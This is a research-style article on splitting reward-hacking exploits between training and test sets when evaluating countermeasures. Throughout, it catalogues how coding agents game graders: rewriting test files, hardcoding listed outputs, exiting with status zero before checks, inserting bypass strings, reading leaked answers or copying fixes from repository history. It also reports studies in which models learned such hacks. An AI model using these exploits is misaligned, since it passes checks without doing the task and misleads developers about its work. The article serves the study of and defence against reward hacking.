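# Choosing how to split reward exploits between training and testing

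## What a split of exploits between training and testing shows

Reward hacking is when an AI system gets a high score from a training or evaluation signal without doing the intended task. It matters most for systems that learn from scores. In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task many times, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a shortcut earns the same score as doing the task as intended, training makes the shortcut more likely too. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for cases where the system exploits the reward or the measurement itself, and distinguishes it from specification gaming, the broader phenomenon of meeting the letter of an objective but missing its purpose.

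Developers try to reduce reward hacking with countermeasures, which are changes to training such as a penalty whenever a monitoring program flags a suspicious answer. To find out whether a countermeasure works, an experimenter can split the ways of cheating, training with some and testing with others. The same countermeasure can look excellent or useless depending on how the experimenter makes the split.

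### A coding task with three exploits

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) puts a coding agent, a language model that can open files and run commands, into a folder with four files. `problem.md` states the problem, `solution.py` holds a template for the answer, `test_cases.json` lists inputs with their expected outputs, and `test.py` runs the agent's program on those inputs and compares the results. The agent can read, edit and run all four. Suppose the problem is to work out how many rooms an office needs from a list of meeting times. The task, the prompt, the files, the agent's tools and the scoring code together make up the environment, and `test.py` is the grader, which assigns the score.

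An exploit is one concrete way of reward hacking in a given environment, and this environment has at least three. The agent can edit the tests, for instance by rewriting `test.py` so that every solution passes. It can hardcode the outputs, so that `solution.py` contains a table of the listed inputs and their answers but no code that counts rooms. Or it can make the grader report success before comparing any results. The coding environment in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) allowed an exploit of this third kind, in which the program calls `sys.exit(0)` before any test assertion (a line that checks one result) has run. An exit status of zero normally means that a program finished without errors, so a grader that relies on it records a pass.

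*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that covers all of these. Its task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, again with a solution file and an editable test file. The proxy reward, R_proxy, is 1 if the test file reports a pass. The true reward, R_true, is 1 if the expression reaches the original target using the original numbers. Training does not use R_true. An attempt is reward hacking when R_proxy = 1 and R_true = 0.

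R_true is easy to compute for an arithmetic puzzle but not for the meeting-room program. Gabor and colleagues approximated it by holding out 30 percent of the test cases, up to ten per problem. A program that only stores the visible answers will probably fail those cases. Held-out test cases are used to catch an exploit, while a held-out exploit is a whole method of cheating that the experimenter keeps out of training and uses only for testing.

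### What a test on the trained exploits leaves unknown

Suppose a developer penalises every attempt that changes `test.py` or `test_cases.json`, and after training the agent no longer edits either file. The agent may now solve problems on which it used to cheat, or it may have learned only to leave those two files alone and hardcode the outputs instead. It would leave the files alone in both cases, so checking for more test edits can't distinguish them. Checking for hardcoding can, at least in part, because the agent can hardcode outputs without changing either file.

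This is a realistic worry, since models given the same task can cheat in different ways. Khalifa and colleagues compared two models of the Qwen2.5 family on their puzzle. The larger one had first learned from example solutions, about 1.2 percent of which were hacks, and nearly all of its own hacks overrode the check in the test file. The smaller one, trained with reinforcement learning alone, never edited the test file. In about 60 percent of its attempts, it changed the target number in the solution file to one it could reach. A developer who looked only for edits to the test file would have counted no hacks in the smaller model.

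Closing loopholes one at a time has a similar problem. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulated repeated rounds of patching, in which new rules blocked the loopholes a model had found. Many of the rules addressed the visible form of a loophole, and later outputs satisfied the wording while using the same underlying method. The patches changed the rules but not the model, so the finding applies to training countermeasures only by analogy, though the analogy seems close.

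Even without countermeasures, a model's good behaviour on one exploit is weak evidence that it will behave well on another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 text games with four types of hack. A model's tendency to hack in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another, and hacking rates varied widely within types as well as between them.

Another reason to hold exploits out is practical, since a developer can train only against exploits that somebody has already found. Held-out exploits stand in for the rest, but imperfectly, because the experimenter picks them from a list that exists before training starts, whereas a model under training pressure may find exploits that get around the countermeasure itself. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of evaluation and safety research, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) make this distinction for defences against jailbreaks, which are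 prompts that get a model to drop its safety training. Held-out attacks test whether a defence generalizes across a declared distribution of attacks, while adaptive attacks, which an attacker redesigns with the defence in view, test whether the defence has merely moved the weak point elsewhere. They consider both tests necessary to tell a broad gain from the suppression of particular attacks.

### The axis, and four labels for an episode

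The axis of a split is the property that differs between the training and test groups. An episode is one attempt by a model at one task in one environment. Four labels per episode are enough to identify the axis of any split.

The mechanism is how the exploit obtains the score: which part of the evaluation it acts on, and what it does to it. Editing the tests changes the checker. Hardcoding leaves the checker intact and supplies it with stored answers, and the early exit ends the process before checking starts. (Whether rewriting `test.py` and altering the expected outputs in `test_cases.json` count as one type of exploit or two is a separate problem.)

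The task domain is the kind of work the task involves. The meeting-room problem is a coding task. A medical quiz with its answer file in the same folder is in a different domain, but an agent could still cheat on it in familiar ways, by changing the answer file to match its guesses or by copying the answers from it.

Surface form covers wording, file names, the particular problem, and other details that can change while mechanism and domain stay the same. For example, a problem about meeting rooms can become one about railway platforms, and `test_cases.json` can be renamed `checks.json`.

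Environment features are properties of the set-up around the attempt, such as whether the agent has write access to the tests, whether the prompt hints at a loophole, and whether an honest program can pass at all. They can matter a great deal. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5, hardcoded answers on 0.7 percent of the 145 clearly stated problems that Gabor and colleagues gave it. It hardcoded answers on four of nine further problems, where the tests contradicted the problem statement or accepted only one of several correct answers. The difference is large, though nine problems is a small sample.

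Eight episodes could combine two mechanisms, two domains and two file names, with the same environment features throughout. An experimenter can split them by mechanism, training on test edits and holding out hardcoding; by domain, training on coding and holding out the quiz; or by file name, training on one and holding out the other.

| Episode | Mechanism | Task domain | File with the answers | Split by mechanism | Split by domain | Split by surface form |
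|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | edit the tests | coding | `test_cases.json` | train | train | train |
| 2 | edit the tests | coding | `checks.json` | train | train | test |
| 3 | edit the tests | medical quiz | `test_cases.json` | train | test | train |
| 4 | edit the tests | medical quiz | `checks.json` | train | test | test |
| 5 | hardcode | coding | `test_cases.json` | test | train | train |
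| 6 | hardcode | coding | `checks.json` | test | train | test |
| 7 | hardcode | medical quiz | `test_cases.json` | test | test | train |
| 8 | hardcode | medical quiz | `checks.json` | test | test | test |

Each split puts four episodes in the test group, and any two of the test groups have only two episodes in common. Episode 8 is in all three, but a good result on it means something different under each split. In the split by mechanism, training included medical quizzes and the file name `checks.json`, but no hardcoding. In the split by domain, training included hardcoding but no quizzes. In the split by surface form, training included hardcoding in a quiz, and only the file name is new.

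*ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for trajectory prediction (forecasting where moving things will go), describes this kind of split in general terms, using two functions. The function c maps each scenario s to a description c(s), and f assigns each description to SEEN or UNSEEN. The choice of c sets the axis, and the choice of f sets which part of it to withhold from training. For the episodes in the table, c(s) could be the mechanism, with f assigning "edit the tests" to training and "hardcode" to testing. Changing c creates a new test without new data, and because the format and quality of the data stay fixed, only the shift that the experimenter introduces varies.

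That property holds in the table because the labels there vary independently, which they usually don't in data collected for other purposes. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, merged reward-hacking data from eleven public sources and asked language models to judge which answers were hacks. The four strongest judges with full coverage were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two sources made up of multi-turn tool use than on the others. Quan and colleagues call this comparison descriptive because the task, the mix of exploits, the transcript length and several other properties change along with the tool use, so the gap can't be attributed to tool use alone. A random split can also put an identical prompt in both training and testing, because several of the sources pair one prompt with both a hacking and a clean answer.

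The clearest figures on how much the split alone can change a score come from well outside reward hacking. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) tested 112 model configurations on three splits of the same sensor data. Median macro precision (precision averaged over the classes) was 0.992 under a random split, 0.797 when the test data came from other devices, and 0.532 when they came from other people. The random split was also a poor basis for choosing a model. Among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on it, those with higher scores tended to do worse under the other two splits (rank correlations of −0.56 and −0.65).

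The review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) concludes that the split determines which form of generalization an evaluation measures, and that the right choice depends on the evaluation's purpose. The results therefore don't show that 0.532 is the real performance and the other figures are mistakes. Experimenters need a separate argument for each axis to justify what they claim about a countermeasure.

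### Transfer of hacking, of suppression and of detection

Even after the axis of the split is chosen, "generalized to held-out exploits" can mean three things. In the coding task, transfer of hacking means that training the agent to edit tests also makes it hardcode more often. Transfer of suppression means that penalising test edits also reduces hardcoding, compared with the same training without the penalty. Transfer of detection means that a classifier trained on transcripts of test edits also flags transcripts of hardcoding, which can happen without any change in an agent's behaviour. Each experiment in the following sections is labelled with one of these three names.

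*Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* found that training GPT-3.5 Turbo for reward on four datasets raised its rate of reward hacking 2.6-fold on four held-out ones. A later experiment, EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, used 26 types of coding exploit, each with its own flawed grader. The researchers trained models on examples of 13 types and tested them on the other 13. After this training, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B used the held-out exploits in about 25 percent of cases when the prompt did not ask it to cheat. No run included a penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether penalizing the first 13 types would have protected against the other 13.

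If learning to cheat in one way makes a model cheat in another, the two exploits presumably share a cause. A countermeasure applied to one exploit may sometimes reduce the other by acting on that cause. But a penalty can also teach the model a narrow lesson about particular files or phrases, even when the cheating had a broad cause.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured all three kinds of transfer in one study. They studied sycophancy (agreeing with the user against the facts), length bias (padding answers) and code gaming (hardcoding outputs or manipulating the tests). Their method trains one model, the Hacker, to exploit a reward model, and a classifier, the Auditor, to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activations. The Auditor then cuts the reward for suspicious answers during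 ordinary training.

Going from sycophancy to code gaming, the three measurements came apart:

- Hacking spread. A Hacker trained only on sycophancy gamed 28.3 percent of coding tasks, against 4.2 percent for the model it started from.
- Detection hardly spread. The sycophancy-trained Auditor reached an AUC of 0.58 on code gaming, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An Auditor trained on code gaming reached 0.84.
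- Suppression spread in part. The sycophancy-trained defence lowered code gaming from 61.3 to 48.2 percent, where a defence trained on code gaming lowered it to 19.6.

The borrowed defence achieved about a third of the reduction, with a detector only slightly better than chance. This may be because withholding reward more or less at random slows all learning, including the learning of exploits. Detection and suppression both transferred well between sycophancy and length bias (AUC 0.75 to 0.77), so the gap appears only for some pairs of exploits. The three scenarios also differ in both domain and mechanism, so we can't tell from these figures which difference hindered transfer.

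How well a monitor detects an exploit can differ from how well it suppresses that exploit, even when the exploit stays the same. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it limited reward hacking once a model was learning against it.

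## What counts as one type of exploit

To split exploits by mechanism, an experimenter must decide before training which ones share a mechanism. For example, rewriting `test.py` and changing the expected outputs in `test_cases.json` could count as one mechanism or two. Training on one and testing on the other gives little evidence of generalization if they share a mechanism and more if they don't, though the test may still be easy.

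### Three questions about an exploit

To compare two exploits, an experimenter can turn the two parts of the definition of mechanism into questions and add one about access.

- Which part of the evaluation does the exploit act on? It may be the tests, the expected outputs, the code that compares results with them, the signal that reports success, or the data that comes with the task.
- What does the agent do to that part? It can read it, overwrite it, bypass it so that it never runs, or overfit to it (fit the particular cases the grader scores and nothing beyond them).
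- What access does the agent need? It might need permission to write to the test folder, permission to read a file, a network connection, or only the ability to submit an answer.

| Exploit in the coding task | Part acted on | What the agent does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite `test.py` so that everything passes | comparison code | overwrites it | write access to `test.py` |
| Change the answers in `test_cases.json` | expected outputs | overwrites them | write access to `test_cases.json` |
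| Hardcode the listed outputs | expected outputs | reads them and overfits | sight of the listed outputs |
| Exit with status zero before any check | success signal | bypasses the checks | a grader that trusts the exit status of the agent's program |

Changing the answers acts on the same part as hardcoding, but the agent edits that part, as it does when rewriting `test.py`. The questions show how two exploits are alike and how they differ, but not which difference matters most. That depends partly on the countermeasure. A penalty for changing either file applies to both edits, while locking only `test.py` during training prevents the agent from rewriting the tests but not from changing the answers.

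### Four taxonomies side by side

Four works from 2026 sort coding agents' cheating into types, each for its own purpose. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding agent at Microsoft Research and looked for reward hacking in its attempts to repair real software repositories. Their rubric has 17 numbered codes, 11 of which can make an attempt count as a hack. Of the other six, three only select attempts for review, two record misleading claims about testing, and one marks empty submissions.

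*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) lists seven behaviours that the team's reviewers looked for in training runs on similar repair tasks. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) gave eight models problems from *EVILGENIE* with faulty tests and used only two classes, hardcoding and modifying the test files. It detected them with a language model that reads the submitted code and an audit that checks whether `test.py` or `test_cases.json` changed. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) covers only attempts to find an existing fix and sorts them into three tiers with 15 coded patterns.

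The table places seven exploits according to the published definitions. A dash means that the taxonomy has no class for the exploit.

| Exploit | Kim and colleagues | *The Verification Horizon* | Gomez | Gui |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken a test that the grader later restores | weakening a graded test (RH6) | test-oracle tampering | modifying test files | – |
| Weaken a test that stays as edited | weakening an unprotected test (RH7) | test-oracle tampering | modifying test files | – |
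| Mark an existing test to be skipped | skip marker inserted (RH10) | test-oracle tampering | modifying test files | – |
| Change which tests run through the test runner's settings | harness tampering (RH11) | evaluation-harness tampering | – | – |
| Return a stored answer for a known input | narrow special-case fix (RH14) | visible-test overfitting | hardcoding | – |
| Copy the real fix from later repository history | hidden fix obtained (RH4) | repository-history mining | – | future mining or hidden recovery |
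| Download the real fix | upstream-fix retrieval (RH1), hidden fix obtained (RH4) | solution artifact retrieval | – | future mining |

The first three rows count as three types for Kim and colleagues but as one type in each of the next two columns. Kim and colleagues separate the two kinds of weakened test because their grader overwrites some test files before it runs them. An edit to one of those files shows intent but earns no reward, while an edit to any other test file survives and can hide a failure. The agent does the same thing in both cases, and only the environment's response differs.

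Kim and colleagues therefore judge, for each code, whether the behaviour was present and whether it could plausibly have changed the reward. The second judgement matters more when choosing exploits for training. If the grader always undoes an edit, the attempted hack never gets the score, so reinforcement learning doesn't reinforce it. Including that edit in the training group increases the number of exploit types without adding any pressure to cheat.

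Boundaries can also be unclear within one taxonomy. *The Verification Horizon* lists skip markers under test-oracle tampering, but its worked example of harness tampering is an agent that plans to add a marker to skip tests on certain software versions. Two careful reviewers could label that edit differently. If one category is used for training and the other for testing, the reviewer's label would then decide which set the edit goes into.

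### Hardcoding from the prompt and from an opened file

Suppose the description of the meeting-room problem includes two worked examples with answers. One agent stores those two answers in its program. Another copies all the answers from `test_cases.json` into its program. Gomez's definition of hardcoding covers both, since it includes storing answers from the problem statement or a visible test example, and any lookup that returns a stored value.

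The two agents act on the same part and do the same thing to it, but the first needs only the prompt, while the second needs access to the test file. Hiding the test file would stop only the second agent, whereas a judge that reads the final program could flag both. The submitted code may not show which agent wrote it, so telling them apart may require a record of the files each one opened.

For most splits, it is reasonable to treat hardcoding as one mechanism and to label separately whether the model opened the test file or worked from the prompt. The label is essential if the countermeasure monitors file access. Hardcoding from the prompt never triggers a penalty for opening the test file, so it is a harder test of that penalty than the shared name "hardcoding" suggests.

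### Recovering the real fix

Tasks built from real repositories allow an exploit that the meeting-room problem does not. The environment's builders take a bug that somebody has already fixed and reset the code to its state before the fix. If they leave later commits (saved versions of the code) in the repository, an agent can find the fix there and copy it.

Copying an existing fix doesn't meet the condition from *Countdown-Code*, which required a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The copied fix is correct, so both rewards equal 1, and it will also pass held-out test cases. Copying counts as reward hacking only if the intended task includes working out the fix. Kim and colleagues include this in their definition, which covers obtaining the fix or the hidden tests through a channel meant to stay hidden. In terms of the three questions, the agent reads an answer that the designers meant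 to withhold, and it needs access to either the later commits or a network connection.

Looking through commit history is also ordinary debugging, and the taxonomies differ on when it counts as an exploit. Kim and colleagues treat reading earlier commits as legitimate. They count a copied fix as an exploit only with evidence that the content dates from after the starting point, concerns the same bug and influenced the submission. Obtaining hidden tests, by contrast, is enough to count. The distinction matters a great deal in practice. Kim and colleagues report a precision of 31 in 546 for their first-stage search rules, which flag history commands among other things.

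Gui counts attempts, even in an environment from which he had removed every later commit. He treats routine browsing of the full history as honest, even if it reveals later commits, and he excludes recall, where a model reproduces a fix it remembers from training. His tiers rise with distance from normal engineering work, starting with later branches, then the repository's raw storage, then the rest of the file system.

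*The Verification Horizon* counts repository-history mining more broadly and reports it in 21.1 percent of training attempts. Those attempts passed the tests 56.6 percent of the time, against 60.0 percent for all attempts. The Qwen Team had already deleted commits made after the fix, which probably explains why the searches didn't help. Agents retrieved an explicit solution, such as a published patch, in only 4.3 percent of attempts, but 72.3 percent of those passed. The agents may have had the same aim in both cases, but a model in training would have had more to gain from retrieving a solution.

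### A shortcut in the data

In the exploits described so far, the agent tampers with the grader or gets hold of answers. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) has three tasks in which the shortcut is in the data instead. The agent gets a table of training examples and a public test set, and edits one program that predicts a target value from 50 numeric features. A read-only evaluator scores the predictions on the public test set. The program is also scored on a hidden test set that lacks the shortcut, so a large gap between the two scores reveals a hack.

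In the entity-overlap task, groups of rows come from the same source, such as one user. The target for a row from entity e is

y = βᵀx + b_e + noise,

where x holds the features, β is a fixed list of weights, and b_e is an offset that belongs to the entity and has nothing to do with the features. About 40 percent of the variance in y comes from the features, 40 percent from the offset and 20 percent from noise. An honest model can learn only the feature part, so at best it leaves about 60 percent of the variance unexplained. But each entity contributes four rows to training and one to the public test. Averaging the four known targets recovers most of the offset and leaves about 25 percent unexplained. On the hidden test set every entity is new, and the average is useless.

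The near-duplicate task has no entity labels. Each public test row has four near-copies in the training data with exactly the same target, so an agent can find the nearest training row and copy its target. In the no-signal task, the features are random noise and each label is a coin flip, so a model can score above 50 percent on the public test only by luck or by fitting those particular labels.

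Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents on the three tasks, and language-model judges labelled 57.1 percent of the runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5 percent for entity overlap, 72.5 percent for near-duplicates and 16.3 percent for the no-signal task. Half of the runs included a rule against relying on leakage, duplication or entity overlap, but the rule lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points on average.

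The low rate on the no-signal task depends partly on a labelling rule. Agents often read the public test labels, against their instructions, and used them to compare candidate models. The judges did not count this as hacking if the submitted program contained no trace of the leak and scored near chance on the hidden set. Even with that rule, one judge flagged 11.7 percent of these runs and the other flagged 21.0 percent.

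The judges' definition doesn't require intent, since it includes ordinary optimization that settles on a flawed measure. A reader who requires intent will find the 82.5 percent too high. They could object that averaging by user is normal practice when the same users will return, and that half of the agents had no warning that they wouldn't.

When splitting exploits between training and testing, the important feature of data shortcuts is how little access they require. An agent can exploit entity overlap or near-duplicates without forbidden files or write permission. A countermeasure trained on test edits and hardcoding may have taught a model to avoid certain files, which doesn't prevent these exploits. Data shortcuts are therefore a hard held-out group for countermeasures trained on coding exploits, although the task domain changes along with the mechanism.

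It is less clear whether the three tasks contain three mechanisms. Prasad and colleagues distinguish the tasks by how the answer reaches the model, which can be through shared sources, similar features, or the evaluator. Their second-stage judge uses broader families, including leaking benchmark data and overfitting to repeated exposure. Entity overlap and near-duplicates both seem to belong to the leakage family. If they do, training on one and testing on the other stays within one type.

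### Grain

Grain is how finely one divides exploits into types. An agent that deletes an assertion has also weakened a test, edited a test file and changed the checker. All four descriptions are true and answer the three questions, so the questions can't determine the right level. Gomez has two types, Quan and colleagues sort their data into six categories, and *The Verification Horizon* has seven types. Kim and colleagues have 11 that count towards a verdict, and EleutherAI's experiment used 26.

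How finely exploits are divided changes what counts as a held-out type. Suppose an experimenter trains a countermeasure on weakened assertions and tests it on skip markers. Under Kim and colleagues' codes, skip markers are a held-out mechanism. Under Gomez's classes, both exploits are the same type, and a model that has only learned to leave test files alone will do well. Fine categories make it easy to hold out a type, but also easy to leave a similar one in training.

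Coarse grain has the opposite fault, because one figure for a broad type can hide differences inside it. Gomez's results show how much a merger could conceal. Without any intervention, 85 of 360 runs involved hacking, 50 by hardcoding and 35 by modifying test files. A written policy that prohibited both reduced hardcoding to 12 runs but test-file changes only to 23. Adding a tool for reporting faulty tests brought the figures down to 4 and 15. A single class would have shown a fall from 85 to 19 and concealed that most of what remained was of one kind. (All 19 came from two Gemini models, so the difference may reflect those models more than the two exploits.)

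*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors agent benchmarks for reward hacking. It treats each weakness that an agent could exploit as a "vector", by analogy with software security. Two failures belong in the same group only if they violate the same boundary and call for the same evidence and the same repair, so a similar point of attack is not enough.

By this principle, rewriting `test.py` and changing `test_cases.json` in the meeting-room problem are one type of exploit. Both put the agent's edits into the grader, a log of file changes exposes both, and restoring the original files before scoring fixes both. Hardcoding is another type, because restoring the files doesn't fix it. Fixing it requires hidden test cases.

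This principle is for repairing environments, but a countermeasure changes a model. The model may learn and unlearn two exploits separately even if the same repair fixes both, and a single habit may produce exploits that need different repairs. No taxonomy can settle this in advance, because the experiment is meant to find out how the model generalizes. Experimenters can publish their labels at more than one level of detail, so that others can check whether a good result on held-out types still holds when closely related exploits are put on the same side of the train-test split.

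### Runs that use several exploits

A single run can contain several exploits, but a split has to put the run in either training or testing. Kim and colleagues assign each code independently and call a run a hack if at least one score-relevant code is confirmed. That works for counting hacks but doesn't determine where a run with two codes belongs in a split. Gomez's two counts, 50 and 35, add up to the 85 hacked runs, so each run there has one label. The judge in *BAITBENCH* may name several families for one run and lists the best-supported family first.

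Zheng and colleagues record more of each exploit's structure. They drew 456 runs, labelled by human reviewers, from more than 31,000 public agent runs, and 69 percent of the 456 contained at least one exploit. The reviewers noted the chain of vectors in each exploit and the condition that first made it possible.

Two of their cases show why a chain is useful. In a theorem-proving task, an agent submitted source code that switched off part of the proof checker, which then accepted an invalid proof. In a task about matching telecom records, an agent downloaded the hidden labels and submitted answers derived from them. Both runs got full marks. Zheng and colleagues trace the first chain to agent-controlled code entering the check and the second to exposed answers. Both chains end at the same weakness, a scoring procedure that could not detect whether the agent had done the intended task. Labeling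 runs by the last link would put both cases in one type, while labeling them by the first link would separate them.

The theorem-proving run also included an abandoned attempt to edit a stored build, which never reached the submission and did not cause the score. When splitting exploits, it is sensible to ask of each step whether the run would still have got its score without it. Steps that made no difference can go into the notes. If several necessary steps formed one chain, one primary label is enough, as long as the experimenter always takes it from the same position in the chain.

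When a run uses two exploits that would each have earned the score alone, it should be labeled as both types. For example, an agent might rewrite `test.py` so that everything passes and also hardcode every listed output. If the split trains on test edits and holds out hardcoding, putting this run in training exposes the model to the held-out exploit, while putting it in testing includes an exploit the model has already seen. The cleanest choice is to leave such runs out of both groups and report how many there were.

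Leaving runs out is simple when the training data is a fixed set of transcripts. In reinforcement learning, though, the model produces its own runs, and it may start hardcoding in an environment built for test edits. The experimenter then has to search the training transcripts for the held-out mechanism, because the environment labels don't record which exploits the model used.

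## Holding out exploits by mechanism

The most direct test of generalization is to train on some exploit types and test on the others, while keeping the kind of task the same. For example, an experimenter might train a coding agent in environments where it can exit before the checks run, then test it on coding problems where the only exploit is to read a leaked answer.

The meeting-room problem is a poor environment for this test because it allows test edits, hardcoding and early exits. A model that learned to exit early in training could do the same when tested on hardcoding, and its score would then not measure hardcoding. A split by mechanism works best when each environment allows only one kind of exploit and the experimenter knows which.

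### One weak grader for each exploit

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that works on open language models, built the 26 exploit types mentioned earlier this way, in a library of coding problems called djinn. Each type's grader has one deliberate flaw that the other graders lack. The early exit gets past one grader. Another accepts the text `ERROR_CODE_42` as a successful result, so a program that returns it for every input passes. Neither trick works on the other grader.

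A submission counts as a hack when it passes the weak grader but fails a separate, secure grader that has none of the flaws. *Countdown-Code* uses this condition, with the weak grader giving the proxy reward and the secure grader giving the true reward. The rule also flags some honest attempts, because a buggy program can pass a weak grader whose tests miss the bug. EleutherAI found that many of the apparent hacks in an early version of the data were honest but buggy attempts.

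Each problem also includes a hint from which a model could, in principle, work out the exploit. EleutherAI disguises the hints as specifications, logs or error messages. A model tested on a held-out exploit has never trained on it, but has just read a clue to it. Success shows that the model will act on an unfamiliar kind of clue, but doesn't show that it can find a flaw without one.

### Thirteen types in training, thirteen in the test

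EleutherAI first tried to produce reward hacking with reinforcement learning, mainly on the 8B and 14B versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3. It varied the number of turns, the mix of exploits and the training settings, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. It then switched to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. It trained four models, Qwen 3 4B and 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, for ten passes each over 371 examples from the 13 training types.

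When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded on about 35 percent of the held-out exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B hacked at the 25 percent rate already mentioned, while Qwen 3 32B fell below 5 percent. (Qwen 3 4B was too weak a programmer to be informative. Much of its apparent hacking came from honest programs that missed edge cases.)

Asking for hacks tests whether a model can carry out an exploit, while leaving the request out tests whether it tends to. After training, the two models were about equally able to use exploits they had not trained on, but only GPT-OSS had become much more inclined to use them. Testing a countermeasure requires a model that already has that inclination. Without the request, Qwen 3 32B did almost no held-out hacking, so any countermeasure would look successful on it.

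The training seems to have mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked, which matters for judging how new the held-out types were to them.

### Fourteen types in training, ten in the test

EleutherAI later studied whether researchers can predict, early in training, which exploits a model will learn. The study used a larger version of djinn and a different split, with 14 exploit types (674 problems) for training and 12 (611 problems) held out. The researchers dropped two of the held-out types because the problems were poor, leaving ten types and 583 problems for testing. At least one exploit, replacing the grader's functions with Python's mocking tools, was held out in the earlier study but used for training in this one.

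EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on exploits and saved checkpoints during training. It then measured how often each checkpoint exploited the test problems when the prompt included the hint but nothing else that encouraged cheating. On four of the test types, the model produced no exploits before checkpoint 25.

| Checkpoint | Exploit rate, all types | Exploit rate, four late types |
|---|---|---|
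| 1 | 0.03% | 0 |
| 6 | 0.3% | 0 |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0 |
| 25 | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 4.0% |
| 76 | 35% | 33% |
| 100 | 44% | 39% |
| 228 | 61% | 44% |

Two models fine-tuned on other data, one on ordinary benchmark problems and one on "misaligned" examples, never passed 10 percent on any type, so fine-tuning alone didn't cause the rise. The 61 percent is much higher than the 25 percent in the earlier study, but the two figures don't show a trend because the split, the amount of training and the problems all changed. The rate also varied by category. EleutherAI reports that the model eventually used every category of test exploit, but also that two categories never passed 10 percent. Both can be true if a category counts as exploited after a few successes.

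EleutherAI's description of the training data contains a more serious inconsistency. In the main text, the researchers say they trained the model on the training exploits, but a few lines later they give the data as "the test split (611 problems)". In the appendix, the 674 problems of the 14 training types are for fine-tuning, and the held-out group has 611 problems. If the model did train on those 611 problems, the table shows how fast it learned the exploits it practised and doesn't measure transfer.

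The published step counts don't settle the question. At four problems per step, 282 steps came to about 1.9 passes through the data, so one pass covered roughly 590 problems. That is closer to 611 than to 674, but setting aside a tenth of the 674 for validation would leave about 607. The passage with the 611 figure also lists checkpoints (steps 1, 5, 14, 27 and so on) that don't match those in the results, so it may describe another run, possibly that of the second copy of the model, which EleutherAI deliberately trained on the test exploits. EleutherAI also says that exploiting the test types required some generalization because they did not overlap with the training set. The write-up most likely contains a mistake, but until someone confirms that, the earlier study is safer evidence that hacking spreads across mechanisms.

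The researchers used the second copy for the prediction task. It wrote reasoning that led towards exploits, and they put the opening words of that reasoning into the original model's own reasoning to estimate how likely the original was to hack unaided. The trend in these estimates over the first few checkpoints predicted, with an AUC of 1.00 over 16 cases, which exploits the model would learn. This is not evidence that detection transfers across mechanisms, since the copy had already trained on the exploits it helped to predict. EleutherAI also calls the task unrealistically easy, because it mostly amounted to telling an exploit-trained model from models trained on other data.

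### How different the held-out types were

Both studies separated the training and test types by name, but as the previous section showed, types with different names can share a mechanism. The later study's appendix describes every type in enough detail to check for this. The table sorts that study's 24 types into five broad families, which are this report's grouping rather than EleutherAI's. The grouping uses the published descriptions to identify which part of the evaluation each exploit acts on and what it does to that part. Some placements are arguable.

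| Family | Types in training | Problems | Types in the test | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read leaked answers | from the question (83), a file (70), an exposed object (65) or a log (16) | 234 | from a function argument (59), a helper module (88), the call stack (61) or a tracing hook (16) | 224 |
| Trigger a bypass or a false success signal | raise a skip error (125), exit with status zero (70), emit a log message or warning (64), set an environment variable (59), put a magic token in a comment (15), import a debug module (14) | 347 | return a magic error code (51), stall and print trigger text (88), put a magic string in a comment (77) | 216 |
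| Tamper with the comparison | make every equality check true (52), patch the comparison functions (6), alter the input from which the grader recomputes the answer (2) | 60 | none | 0 |
| Exploit weak tests | too few test cases (33) | 33 | a small, fixed set of tests (87) | 87 |
| Supply one's own check | none | 0 | submit one's own test cases (24) or one's own validator (32) | 56 |
| Total | 14 types | 674 | 10 types | 583 |

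Eight of the ten test types belong to the same family as a type used in training. In the closest pair, the weak grader skips its tests if it finds a particular string. The training type uses a magic token such as `ALLOW_INSECURE_PASS` in a comment, and the test type uses the string `BYPASS_VERIFICATION_CHECK`. Only the string differs, since both types act on the same part, take the same action and need the same access. The 77 test problems of this type would suit a split by surface form better than one by mechanism, though the model saw only 15 training problems of the matching type.

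The two types without a sibling are what EleutherAI calls "honor system" types, in which the weak grader relies on a check that the submission supplies. In one, the program supplies test cases that match its own wrong output. In the other, it supplies a validator that always returns true. Together they account for 56 of the 583 test problems, or 9.6 percent. EleutherAI leaves hardcoding and stalling out of its main analyses because sloppy code can produce both by accident. Among the eight remaining types, the honor-system types account for 56 of 408 problems, or about 14 percent.

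Other people could draw the families differently, and the share of unfamiliar problems moves when they do:

- Stalling could count as a technique of its own, since the program has to run slowly as well as print the right text. The share without a sibling then rises to 144 of 583, or 25 percent.
- Walking the call stack and installing a tracing hook both recover answers from the running grader's memory. The nearest trained type reads an object that the grader has left in plain view, which takes much less skill. If these two types also count as new, along with stalling, the share reaches 221 of 583, or 38 percent.
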